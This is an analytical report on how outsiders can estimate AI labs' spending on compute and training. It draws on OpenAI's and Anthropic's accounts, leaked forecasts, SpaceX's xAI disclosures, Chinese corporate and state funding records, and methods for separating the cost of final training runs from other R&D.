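Zitron (2026) took the nearly eightfold increase in his headline, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, from the last row. The operating loss rose only 2.4 times and total costs 2.7 times. The $38.5 billion loss also excludes $21.8 billion that OpenAI assigned to "noncontrolling" interests, a term companies normally use for other owners of their subsidiaries. That assignment does not change how much OpenAI spent, so the $34 billion is the figure to use.

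These are the best figures available for OpenAI, but most readers have only Zitron's summary, without the notes that define each line. Zitron wrote that he did not know why OpenAI had subtracted $3.74 billion from its 2024 loss. The accounts stop at the end of 2025, and OpenAI has grown quickly since. Xataka reports an operating loss of about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion for July to September 2026, which implies costs of about $23.5 billion in one quarter, more than two-thirds of the total for 2025.

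### Leaked forecasts and investor presentations

Cash burn is the cash a company pays out minus the cash its business brings in, not counting new funding. The first three rows of the table come from The Information's reporting, as described in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. The last row comes from Reuters (2026), which also cites The Information.

| When OpenAI made the forecast | Cash burn in 2026, $ billion | Cash burn in 2027, $ billion |
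|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 8 | 20 |
| July–September 2025 | 17 | 35 |
| January–March 2026 | 25 | 57 |
| Reported December 2026 | 45 | 40 |

OpenAI's 2026 forecast rose more than fivefold in under two years, including an 80% increase after the year had begun. Old forecasts also remain in published articles. The Economist's *OpenAI faces a make-or-break year in 2026* used the $17 billion figure in December 2025, shortly before OpenAI raised it to $25 billion.

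OpenAI now forecasts a lower cash burn for 2027 than it did early in 2026, but its planned spending may not have fallen. Adding forecast revenue to forecast burn gives only a rough estimate of total cash spending, because customers may pay before or after a company records the revenue.

| Forecast | Revenue, $ billion | Cash burn, $ billion | Implied spending, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2026, made early in 2026 | 30 | 25 | 55 |
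| For 2026, reported in December | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| For 2027, made early in 2026 | 62 | 57 | 119 |
| For 2027, reported in December | 105 | 40 | 145 |

The forecast for OpenAI's 2027 cash burn fell by $17 billion, while implied spending rose by $26 billion. The lower burn depends on OpenAI tripling its revenue in a year. If revenue falls short, the company will have to raise more money or cut spending.

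Some of the extra spending in 2026 may not have bought more computing power. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI described its hardware costs as "unprecedented". The Decoder reports that in 2025 OpenAI also had to buy expensive capacity at short notice because demand exceeded its expectations. A lab's cash burn can therefore rise unexpectedly because of higher prices or more customers, as well as larger training runs.

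In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July presentation put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, 43% more. Stan cautions that the February figure was for compute alone, so part of the increase may come from a wider definition. The Decoder gives another figure from early 2026, $665 billion for training and running models through 2030, and the July figure is 29% higher than that.

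The intended audience may also have influenced each figure. OpenAI presented the February target as a more moderate plan when investors were worried about its spending. It prepared the July presentation for a computing deal, where it had a reason to look like a large and growing customer. OpenAI could spend much less than either figure, since neither is a contractual commitment.

The July presentation also put cash burn for 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion, down from about $305 billion in a May projection. The yearly forecasts from early 2026 add up to about $179 billion for the same period, after subtracting the cash OpenAI expected to generate in 2030. If all three figures measure burn in the same way, the July figure was lower than May's but still about $100 billion higher than the early-2026 total.

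Stan explains that because partners pay for much of the data center construction, OpenAI's compute plans could grow while its expected cash burn fell. If a partner spends $10 billion on a data center and OpenAI rents it for ten years, OpenAI's cash burn includes only each year's rent. Cash burn will therefore leave out much of what others invest on a lab's behalf.

### Checking estimates against the accounts

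Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from The Information's reports, most of them from late in the year. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was reportedly 40%. Epoch AI counted the other 60% of its $4.5 billion revenue, or $2.7 billion, as inference cost, bringing total compute spending to $6.8 billion.

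Anthropic's prospectus lists $7.33 billion in spending on compute and infrastructure for 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Epoch AI's estimate was 7% too low, though the error may be smaller if "infrastructure" includes costs that Epoch AI did not try to count.

Epoch AI's estimate of total costs was less accurate. Epoch added a reported loss of $5.2 billion to revenue and got $9.7 billion, but the prospectus reported $12.65 billion. The loss figure was EBITDA, which excludes depreciation, and companies often adjust EBITDA to exclude stock-based pay too. Those exclusions probably explain much of the gap of nearly $3 billion.

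The table adds similar comparisons for OpenAI, using estimates based on leaked figures in The Decoder. The "total costs" estimate adds revenue to cash burn, and the cost of serving customers is calculated from a reported gross margin of 33%. The table also includes Anthropic's revenue for January to March 2026, which Augment took from press reports in June when it tried to reconstruct the company's accounts.

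| Item | Estimate, $ billion | Accounts, $ billion | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue, 2025 | 4.5 | Nearly 4.6 | −2% |
| Anthropic revenue, January–March 2026 | 4.8 | About 4.7 | +2% |
| Anthropic compute, 2025 | 6.8 | 7.33 | −7% |
| Anthropic total costs, 2025 | 9.7 | 12.65 | −23% |
| OpenAI revenue, 2025 | 13.1 | 13.07 | Under 1% |
| OpenAI cost of serving customers, 2025 | 8.8 | 7.5 | +17% |
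| OpenAI total costs, 2025 | 21.1 | 34.0 | −38% |
| OpenAI cash at the end of 2025 | About 40 | About 25 | +60% |

Leaked revenue figures were almost exact. Revenue has a fairly standard definition, and these reports came out near or after the end of the period they covered. The larger errors mostly come from equating measures that are defined differently. OpenAI's 33% gross margin was an "adjusted" figure, while its audited accounts imply 43%. The $40 billion of cash may include short-term investments that the accounts list separately.

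OpenAI's cash burn is a poor guide to its costs because many costs don't use cash in the year they are incurred. Paying employees in shares uses no cash, and a company can receive services in December and pay for them in January. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025. An analyst working only from cash burn and revenue would have missed more than a third of OpenAI's costs.

A leaked compute figure for a year that has just ended therefore deserves fairly high confidence, though one close result for Anthropic is not enough to set an error range for other labs. Analysts' estimates of total costs based on EBITDA or cash burn are likely to be too low. Forecasts are even less reliable. OpenAI's early-2026 forecast for that year was less accurate than any of the cost estimates in the table.

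### xAI before and after SpaceX's listing

Epoch AI's method for Anthropic would work badly for xAI, because xAI bought much of its own equipment, and most of that cost appears in its expenses only in later years, as depreciation.

SpaceX's prospectus shows how far investment can exceed the reported loss. Its AI business's operating loss quadrupled in 2025 to more than $6 billion because of higher cloud costs and depreciation on chips. It spent $12.7 billion on AI data centers and chips that year, according to Futurum's *SpaceX S-1*. An outsider who knew only the operating loss, from a leak for example, would have missed most of that investment.

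SpaceX then spent $7.72 billion on AI infrastructure in January to March 2026 and $16.4 billion in July to September. The July to September figure was 84% of the company's total capex, according to Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Sriram reports that SpaceX expects capex to stay near its third-quarter level of $19.6 billion, but Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* gives a forecast of $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter alone. The Hargreaves Lansdown forecast is more specific, but anyone relying on it should check SpaceX's own announcement.

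These figures now come out every quarter, but they have become a worse guide to what xAI spends on its own models. The AI business had revenue of $7.6 billion from July to September, mostly from renting computing power to other developers, including Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI. At the price in the May prospectus, Anthropic's payments would make up about half of that revenue. Much of the equipment SpaceX is buying may therefore train or run its competitors' models.

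The operating result has become harder to interpret too. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the AI business lost $2.47 billion in one quarter before the listing. The business made a profit in July to September, but that reflects rental income and doesn't show whether xAI cut its research. The business also includes the social network X and now Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX acquired, so changes in its costs may be unrelated to xAI's Grok models.

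Analysts cannot assign even the cost of a single site to one lab. When SpaceX published its prospectus in May, it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data center, and its contract with Anthropic covered capacity at the same site. SpaceX said it could later take back capacity it rents out and use it for its own projects, which would increase xAI's computing power without new capex.

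## Reading Chinese company and state spending

China's AI developers also buy chips, rent data centers and raise money from investors, but less of their spending passes through companies that publish accounts. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and the largest user of data centers in China, is private. The Chinese state pays for part of the infrastructure through investment funds, bonds and telecom companies. The table lists the spending from most to least visible.

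| Who spends | Main public records | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu | Quarterly results | How much equipment serves AI, and how much of that trains models |
| State telecom operators | Annual reports, tenders | Who uses the computing power |
| National and local governments | Plans, bond documents, tenders | How much of an announced sum they spent |
| DeepSeek | Company registry | Nearly all spending |
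| ByteDance | Landlords' filings, press reports | Its own accounts |

### Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu

The three listed groups spent $31 billion on capex in the first half of 2026, according to *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) by the US research firm Rhodium Group. Tencent accounted for $12.6 billion of that. It spent another $12.1 billion from July to September, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (2026). Its nine-month total was therefore about twice what it spent in all of 2025.

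Alibaba's capex was $7.5 billion in July to September, 60% more than a year earlier but down from $10.1 billion in the previous quarter. The company attributed the year-on-year increase to more computing power, more expensive chip components, extra general-purpose processors for AI agents and the timing of purchases, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Together the two groups spent $19.7 billion in the quarter, about a quarter of Amazon's capex for the same months.

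Low capex in China can also mean that a company could not get chips. Rhodium Group found that Tencent's spending gradually fell in 2025 because it had trouble buying AI chips, while Alibaba, which designs its own and has more data centers abroad, was less affected. A sudden rise in spending may therefore reflect the delivery of chips that the company wanted a year earlier.

Alibaba has pledged to spend more than 380 billion yuan ($57 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. It spent 31% of that in the two quarters to September 2026, so the pledge is now a poor guide to its yearly spending. In September it announced plans for more than 20 gigawatts of data centers by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Two months later its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said Alibaba might lower its long-term computing target and overall investment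 plan because governments were changing their rules on computing. He still expected investment to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, according to 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

Tencent expects capex to stay near its current peak through 2027 and fall from 2028, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* (2026), but the company has not given a total.

Neither company files a Form 10-Q, and their results announcements give less detail than American reports about what their capital spending bought. Tencent's capex covers computing equipment, data centers, land, office campuses and intellectual property, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026). Unlike with Alphabet, readers can't split the spending between servers and buildings.

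The biggest gap in Tencent's capex figure is the money it pays in advance for computing. Its free cash flow in July to September was negative $10.3 billion, but would have been positive $2.5 billion without these prepayments, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). That puts the prepayments at about $12.8 billion, slightly more than the quarter's capex. Tencent includes them in operating cash flow, where payments for services normally go, so a large part may be for rented capacity. If some of the money is for equipment that Tencent will own, that equipment could appear in capex later, and adding prepayments to capex over several quarters could count the same servers twice.

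Alibaba's capex needs less adjustment. Alibaba (2026) reported operating cash flow of $2.3 billion and free cash flow of negative $5.1 billion for the quarter, so its announced capex is close to the cash it spent.

Unlike its American rivals, Alibaba reports a separate segment for its model laboratory and Qwen apps. The segment had revenue of $0.7 billion and an adjusted loss of $1.6 billion in the quarter, which implies costs of about $2.2 billion after rounding. Apart from costs that the adjusted loss excludes, the segment spent at most this much on model development, because the total also includes the computing used to answer Qwen users' questions.

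### ByteDance

*ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) cites two unnamed people who said the company had raised its 2026 capex budget from a preliminary $24 billion to more than $30 billion, partly because memory chips cost more. *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국* (OhmyNews, 2026), a Korean opinion column, gives a much higher figure of up to $70 billion without citing a source.

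The listed companies' accounts provide a rough check on ByteDance's budget. Goldman Sachs expects ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to spend about $100 billion on capex in 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI大战--中美风格不同*. If Alibaba and Tencent spend as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, the three listed groups will spend at least $70 billion over the year, counting only Baidu's first half. That leaves about $30 billion for ByteDance, which fits the budget Feng reported. A ByteDance budget of $70 billion would bring the four companies' total to $140 billion. The check is weak because Goldman's analysts may have relied on the same press reports, and ByteDance could have raised its budget again since May.

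Loans are another clue to spending. ByteDance was preparing in September to borrow $29.6 billion from a group of banks, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). The loan is about as large as the reported capex budget, but the company could spend it over several years. ByteDance also made a net profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to three people cited in The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, so it could pay for much of its equipment without borrowing.

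ByteDance rents nearly all its data centers, so even an exact capex figure would leave out most of the buildings it uses. The landlords record those construction costs instead. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracked more than 1,000 sites in China and estimated that ByteDance would have about 5.3 gigawatts of capacity there by the end of 2026, compared with 3.9 for Alibaba and 2.4 for Tencent, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026). Some of ByteDance's landlords, such as GDS and VNET, sell shares in the United States, so their filings can show capacity that ByteDance never reports.

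### What the company registry shows about DeepSeek

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026, raising more than $7.4 billion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about $3 billion himself, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. DeepSeek has not published the size of its second round, which followed in the autumn. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* put it at nearly $16 billion, and Chinese media reported 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion).

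In November China's company registry recorded 31 new partners in the investment vehicle for the second round. The registry gives each partner's share but not the price it paid. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) puts the partners' registered contributions at 3.44 billion yuan. That figure understates the size of the round by a factor of about 30, because a company can record a small part of investors' payments as registered capital and treat the rest as a premium.

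The shares still provide a check on the press reports. Tencent reportedly invested 10 billion yuan and holds 9.5653% of the vehicle, which implies a total of 104.5 billion yuan. The investment firm Monolith reportedly put in 7.5 billion yuan for 7.174%, which implies the same total. At that total, the other shares listed in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) also come to round sums, such as 8 billion yuan for China Mobile and 3 billion for China Telecom. So many round sums would be unlikely if the total were wrong. The reported 105.5 billion yuan is within 1% of the implied total.

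The registry doesn't always name whoever supplied the money. Some industrial investors had to join funds that invested on their behalf, and Monolith's fund took money from 13 listed companies, including the video site Bilibili and the drinks chain Mixue. Finding these investors takes a second search, through the fund's partners or the listed companies' announcements.

Much less is public about what DeepSeek buys. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026), but it may have been trained on others. On November 24 the company expanded its registered activities to include importing, exporting and a class of telecom business that covers server rooms and network access, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026). That would fit a plan to run its own data centers, though a company can register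 an activity and never begin it.

In November, *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quoted Liang as saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." DeepSeek has reportedly hired a bank to prepare a listing in Shanghai, and a prospectus could show the company's spending for the first time. MiniMax and Z.ai already break down their spending in their Hong Kong prospectuses.

### State money, channel by channel

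**Investment funds.** The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the government set up in early 2025, put about $150 million into DeepSeek's first funding round. It had considered leading the round, Mint reports, but supplied about 2% of the money. A small state investment like this can still carry influence, because the fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, while the other outside investors went through a partnership that Liang controls and got no vote.

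State-owned companies and funds supplied a reported 27% of the second round, or about $4.2 billion. The registry supports that figure, showing about 25% of the vehicle held by China Mobile, China Telecom, a fund linked to the insurer China Life, and investment companies linked to the financial groups CITIC Securities and CICC. One of the CICC-linked investors is a development fund for Hebei province, whose 1.4348% share implies about $220 million. A reader would have to look up the fund's own partners to learn how much of that came from the province itself.

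**Telecom operators.** China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom are state-controlled but publicly listed, so their annual reports give their capital spending. The relevant part is spending on computing, since much of the rest pays for mobile networks. The operators' stakes in DeepSeek are financial investments, so they don't count as capital spending, though some of the money invested could return to the operators as revenue if DeepSeek rents computing capacity from them.

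**Government bonds.** In June 2026, China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, was drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion over five years on a national network of data centers, according to *China plans $295B AI data center buildout* (Virata, 2026). China Mobile and China Telecom would run the network, and Huawei would supply most of the technology, according to *Искусственный интеллект* (MForum.ru, 2026). Most of the money would come from state funds and government debt, including special bonds that run for more than ten years. The plan does not include what Alibaba and Tencent already intend to spend.

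The plan averages $59 billion a year, but it was still under discussion when the reports appeared. Later evidence should come from bonds issued explicitly to fund the network and from higher computing budgets at the two operators. Adding the operators' spending to the plan's total may count the same money twice.

Local governments also sell special-purpose bonds for particular projects. The bond documents describe the project, its expected cost and the income that should repay the debt, which for a data center is mainly rent. If the documents assume that customers will rent 80% of the machines and later reports show that they rent only 30%, the center is largely idle and the local government may have to cover the repayments.

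**Local computing centers.** A city often builds a center through a company it owns, which invites bids for the building and the servers. The tender notice can specify the chips and computing power required, and the award notice lists the winner and the price. If a city company awards a $70 million contract for 500 servers with eight chips each, it is buying 4,000 chips at $17,500 each, including each chip's share of the server. Company accounts rarely allow such a precise calculation. A canceled or repeated tender can also be a sign that a center is behind schedule.

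Many centers don't buy their equipment outright. About 54.3% of China's computing projects involve finance leasing, according to Huxiu's *荣鼎报告审视中国AI融资* (2026), a summary of the Rhodium report. A center's tender and a leasing company's accounts may therefore record the same machines.

A computing voucher pays part of a company's bill for rented computing. If a start-up rents $1 million of capacity and a city voucher covers 30%, the start-up pays $700,000 and the city pays $300,000. Adding the city's voucher budget to the data center's revenue would count the $300,000 twice. The budget is also only an upper limit on the city's spending, because companies may not claim all of it.

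### Where spending and training come apart

Many data centers announced in China have not been built. SemiAnalysis counted more than 24 gigawatts of finished data centers, about 20 gigawatts under construction or in planning, and another 30 gigawatts that companies or governments had announced but not started. Counting all three groups would make China's capacity look about three times as large as it is.

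Finished data centers can also stand partly empty. Goldman Sachs found in July 2026 that Chinese customers were moving into new data centers more slowly than expected, partly because both domestic and imported chips were scarce. The construction adds to someone's capex, but the empty space can't be used for training until chips arrive.

Chinese chips also deliver less computing power for the money. Goldman Sachs estimates that a unit of computing costs two to four times as much in capex with domestic chips as with imported ones. At that ratio, a company that splits its chip budget evenly between the two gets 63% to 75% of the computing power it would get from imported chips alone. Domestic chips were on course to make up more than half of China's AI chip shipments in 2026, so comparing Chinese and American capex in dollars probably overstates how much computing power China is adding.

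Domestic chips can be used for training despite their lower performance, so it would be wrong to treat them all as equipment for serving customers. ByteDance fully pretrained its Seed-OSS model, released in 2025, on domestic chips and plans to train larger models the same way, according to 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動：陸本土AI晶片將為大規模訓練提供支撐* (2026).

### Capacity rented abroad

Chinese hyperscalers rent about 4 gigawatts of data centers outside China, according to ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР*, which cites SemiAnalysis. That equals almost 30% of the 13.7 gigawatts that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei were due to have in China by the end of 2026. ByteDance is the main tenant of a Bridge Data Centres site in Johor, Malaysia, and also rents in Norway and Finland. The landlord records the building as its own capex. If the landlord or a cloud company also owns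 the chips, almost none of the spending appears in the Chinese tenant's capex.

This missing spending probably matters more for training than its size suggests, because the overseas sites gave Chinese developers access to Nvidia chips they could not import. In November 2026 the US government tightened its rules on such remote access. Tencent then said its next model would take longer to train but that its cloud revenue would not suffer, since domestic chips could handle its cloud customers' work. Z.ai fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and the start-up Moonshot AI warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*.

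The rule may also change how spending is recorded. Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.5 billion buying and renting Nvidia chips and related equipment in 2027, and is considering moving up to half of that to domestic suppliers. If it buys chips in China instead of renting them abroad, its reported capex will rise even if its total spending stays the same. Banks are also responding to the rule by reassessing a $1.2 billion loan for what would be ByteDance's largest data center outside China.

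### Why estimates of China's total differ

Published estimates for 2026 range from about $100 billion to $220 billion. *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports the figures from a research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank. Fintech News Hong Kong (2025) reports the Bank of America estimate, and *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (China Banking News, 2025) reports the Renmin University estimate.

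| Who estimated | Year | Total, $ billion | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | 100 | All capex of ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu |
| Rhodium Group | 2026 | 139 | AI capex of technology groups, telecom operators, data-center owners and labs |
| China Finance 40 Forum team | 2026 | 160 | AI capex across Chinese companies |
| China Finance 40 Forum team | 2026 | 220 | The same capex plus $60 billion for training and running models |
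| Renmin University researchers | 2025 | 69 | AI investment by large technology companies and telecom operators |
| Bank of America | 2025 | 84–98 | National AI capex, including up to $56 billion from government |

The highest 2026 estimate is $81 billion above Rhodium Group's. Spending on training and running models accounts for $60 billion of the difference, and the remaining $21 billion probably comes from counting more companies. Some of the $60 billion may be counted twice. When Moonshot rents servers from Alibaba to train a model, the rent is counted as a training cost, but Alibaba's purchase of those servers is already counted as capital spending.

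The think tank's team compared the $220 billion with an expected $840 billion in the United States to argue that China invests about a quarter as much. But the American figure is close to the roughly $820 billion of capex that the five hyperscalers forecast, so it may include little or none of what American labs pay for training. Comparing only capex gives $160 billion for China against $840 billion for the United States, or 19%. Rhodium Group independently reached 15% to 20%. The team's other ratio, one-eighth, covers only major technology companies and implies about $105 billion for China, almost the same as the Goldman Sachs figure.

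Rhodium Group's $139 billion figure probably includes ByteDance, so adding another $30 billion for it would count it twice. Rhodium says it surveyed 13 listed firms, and ByteDance is not among them, yet it calls ByteDance's higher budget the largest contributor to growth in 2026. The description is also wrong about Huawei, which is one of the 13 but is not publicly listed.

The 2025 estimates with similar coverage agree. Rhodium Group's growth rate of 103% implies about $64 billion, 7% below the Renmin University estimate. Bank of America's total is higher because it includes government spending, but its split between government and companies looks doubtful. Subtracting the full $56 billion for government leaves $28 billion to $42 billion for companies, while SemiAnalysis puts the 2025 capex of just four companies at more than $50 billion. Not all of that capex was for AI, but the bank probably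 expected too much spending from government, too little from companies, or both.

Goldman Sachs warns that capex understates China's computing power because construction is cheaper there and the state pays for much of it. It notes that China had 60% as much data-center capacity as the United States in mid-2025. But capacity is a poor measure of AI spending because it includes ordinary data centers and because, by the bank's estimate, domestic chips do only 10% to 30% as much computing per unit of power as imported ones.

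### Is American spending just as hard to see?

American records have similar gaps. For example, OpenAI does not publish its accounts, and Meta's Hyperion data center is not on Meta's balance sheet. Goldman Sachs estimated global AI capex at $1.019 trillion for 2026, but had to use media reports for private companies, including American ones, according to Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs pegs global AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026* (2026). American companies also build abroad, and the bank found that counting all hyperscaler capex as American AI investment overstates that investment by about $200 billion.

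The comparison holds best for training, because neither Alphabet nor Tencent publishes what it spends on training models. It is much weaker for total investment. Goldman Sachs expects companies to invest $581 billion in AI inside the United States in 2026, of which listed hyperscalers account for $529 billion, or 91%. In China, ByteDance makes up about 30% of the four largest technology companies' combined capex, and the figures for its budget come from unnamed sources.

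Outsiders also have more documents for checking private companies in the United States than in China. Microsoft, Broadcom and SpaceX all published figures that helped show what OpenAI or Anthropic was spending. Rhodium Group found that Chinese AI companies rely on bank loans and share sales and have made little use of bonds. Fewer of them therefore produce the kind of bond documents and rating reports that describe individual data centers in the United States.

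China's company registry is an exception. Within weeks of DeepSeek's second funding round, anyone could use it to look up 31 investors and their exact stakes. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, does not publish companies' shareholders, so a private American lab can raise a similar sum without revealing who supplied it.

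## Separating training from research and from serving customers

Anthropic's prospectus is the best public source on how a frontier lab splits its compute between developing models and serving customers, because it reports both the total cost of compute and the cost of serving customers.

### Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. That total includes cloud fees, data-center rent, equipment leases and energy, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*. Tom's Hardware subtracted the cost of serving paying customers and the estimated cost of serving free Claude users from that total.

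| $ billion | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Minus serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Minus free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

The first two rows come from the prospectus and the last two are estimates. The 2025 column is off by $0.01 billion because of rounding. The remainder is a minimum because the cost of serving customers may include expenses other than compute, such as support staff, and because free access may have cost less than $0.64 billion. If free access had cost nothing, the remainder would be $6.57 billion, only about a tenth higher.

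The share of Anthropic's compute left for training, research and internal use rose from just over half to two-thirds in a year. Anthropic was short of capacity throughout, and Tom's Hardware suggests the shortage helped hold down the cost of serving customers. The share could therefore fall again once new data centers open and Anthropic can meet more customer demand.

Revenue would have been a very poor guide to this split. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold over the year, but the cost of serving customers grew only 2.3-fold. In the first half of 2025, serving customers cost 88 cents per dollar of revenue. An analyst who applied that ratio to the first half of 2026 would have estimated the cost of serving customers at $14.3 billion, far more than Anthropic's entire compute bill.

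### Why R&D includes staff using Claude

Companies classify an expense by its purpose. The computing Claude uses to write code for a customer is a cost of revenue. If an Anthropic engineer requests the same code to improve the next model, no customer pays for it, so the computing cost belongs in R&D with the engineer's salary. Anthropic's sales and operations teams also use Claude, and some of that cost may belong in other expense lines.

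According to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic says the value of this internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, first exceeded its monthly personnel costs, excluding stock-based pay, in April 2026. Anthropic also says that value rose more than 250-fold between January and September, close to doubling every month.

Those clues allow a rough calculation, assuming personnel costs in April were $150 million, or $400,000 a year for each of 4,500 employees. (Zvi puts the headcount at about 5,300 in September.) Serving paying customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of the year. If internal use cost the same 15 cents per dollar and doubled every month, it would have cost about $170 million in the first half, or 3% of the $5.93 billion, and about $1.2 billion from July to September, an eighth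 of that quarter's compute bill.

The assumed payroll could easily be wrong by half, but the growth matters more. In the first half of 2026, nearly all of the remainder probably went to training and research. In later periods, the remainder will include much more everyday use by staff.

### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

The audited accounts that Ed Zitron made public show how OpenAI classified its payments to Microsoft.

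| OpenAI in 2025, $ billion | Expenses to Microsoft | Whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10.59 | 19.18 |
| Cost of revenue | 6.05 | 7.50 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.53 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.04 | 1.57 |
| Total | 17.2 | 34.0 |

R&D made up 62% of the Microsoft total and cost of revenue 35%. Zitron believes the $10.59 billion was most likely the cost of training OpenAI's models. That is reasonable if "training" includes experiments and other research, but most of the money probably did not go to final training runs. The other $8.59 billion of R&D expense covers staff and any research computing from other suppliers, so OpenAI's total R&D compute spending was probably above $10.59 billion.

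Epoch AI nevertheless describes OpenAI's 2025 compute as split roughly evenly between R&D and inference, based on "reported figures" that it does not list. Press reports from before the accounts came out would produce that result. They implied that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on serving customers, and media reports put its cloud spending at $16 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). On those figures, inference took 55% of the compute.

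The accounts suggest a lower share for inference. OpenAI's entire cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, and some of that may not be compute. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, and those payments could be part of the $6.05 billion. They might also explain how OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft alone could exceed its reported cloud spending.

Epoch AI's description could still be right if it refers to what the chips were doing. Researchers also run models, for example to test them or to generate training data. If about $2.6 billion of the computing that Microsoft supplied for R&D (about 24% of the R&D charge) was inference of this kind, the Microsoft total would divide evenly between inference and everything else.

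The accounts are the better guide for estimating investment in new models, because using one model to generate training data helps develop another. About 60% is a sensible central estimate of OpenAI's R&D share in 2025, with 50% as a cautious lower figure.

Both shares leave out the computing Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that including it might raise OpenAI's compute total by about 25%, and by 50% at most. A 25% increase, all of it for inference, would reduce a 62% R&D share to 49%. An analyst comparing labs should therefore check whether each total includes computing for models sold through other companies' clouds.

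### How much goes to final training runs

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with only about a tenth of it going to the final training runs of the models it released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, tested whether the same was true of two much smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai.

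The two labs' prospectuses gave the total for R&D compute but not the cost of the final runs. The researchers estimated that cost from the number of calculations, or FLOP, needed to train each released model:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The study assumed that the labs used Nvidia's H800 chip, which can perform up to 989 trillion calculations per second at the usual numerical precision. For MiniMax-M2, which its developer trained at lower precision, it assumed a peak speed of 1,513 trillion. Utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves in practice, ranged from 15% to 35% for most training, and the price of a chip-hour ranged from $1.50 to $3.

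For example, training a model that needed 3 trillion trillion calculations takes about 3.4 million chip-hours at 25% utilization, which cost $6.7 million at $2 an hour. The estimate falls to $3.6 million with the highest utilization and lowest price, and rises to $16.9 million with the lowest utilization and highest price.

Denain and Wu handled this uncertainty by repeating the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from the ranges. Each time, they applied one utilization rate and one price to every model, because they thought both depend mostly on market conditions at the time. This makes the final range wider than separate draws for each model would, because a high cost for one model can't offset a low cost for another.

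They also allowed for the delay between training a model and releasing it by comparing spending with the models released one quarter later. They compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its releases in calendar 2025, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with its releases from October 2024 to September 2025.

| Lab | R&D compute, $ million | Share for final training runs | Implied cost of final runs, $ million |
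|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5,000 | 9.6% | 480 |
| MiniMax | 141 | 22.6% | 32 |
| Z.ai | 216 | 12.3% | 27 |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training data that a model generates), and models that the labs never released. The main finding looks solid, since MiniMax's final runs would have to have cost more than twice the estimate to reach half of its R&D compute. The differences between the labs are much less certain.

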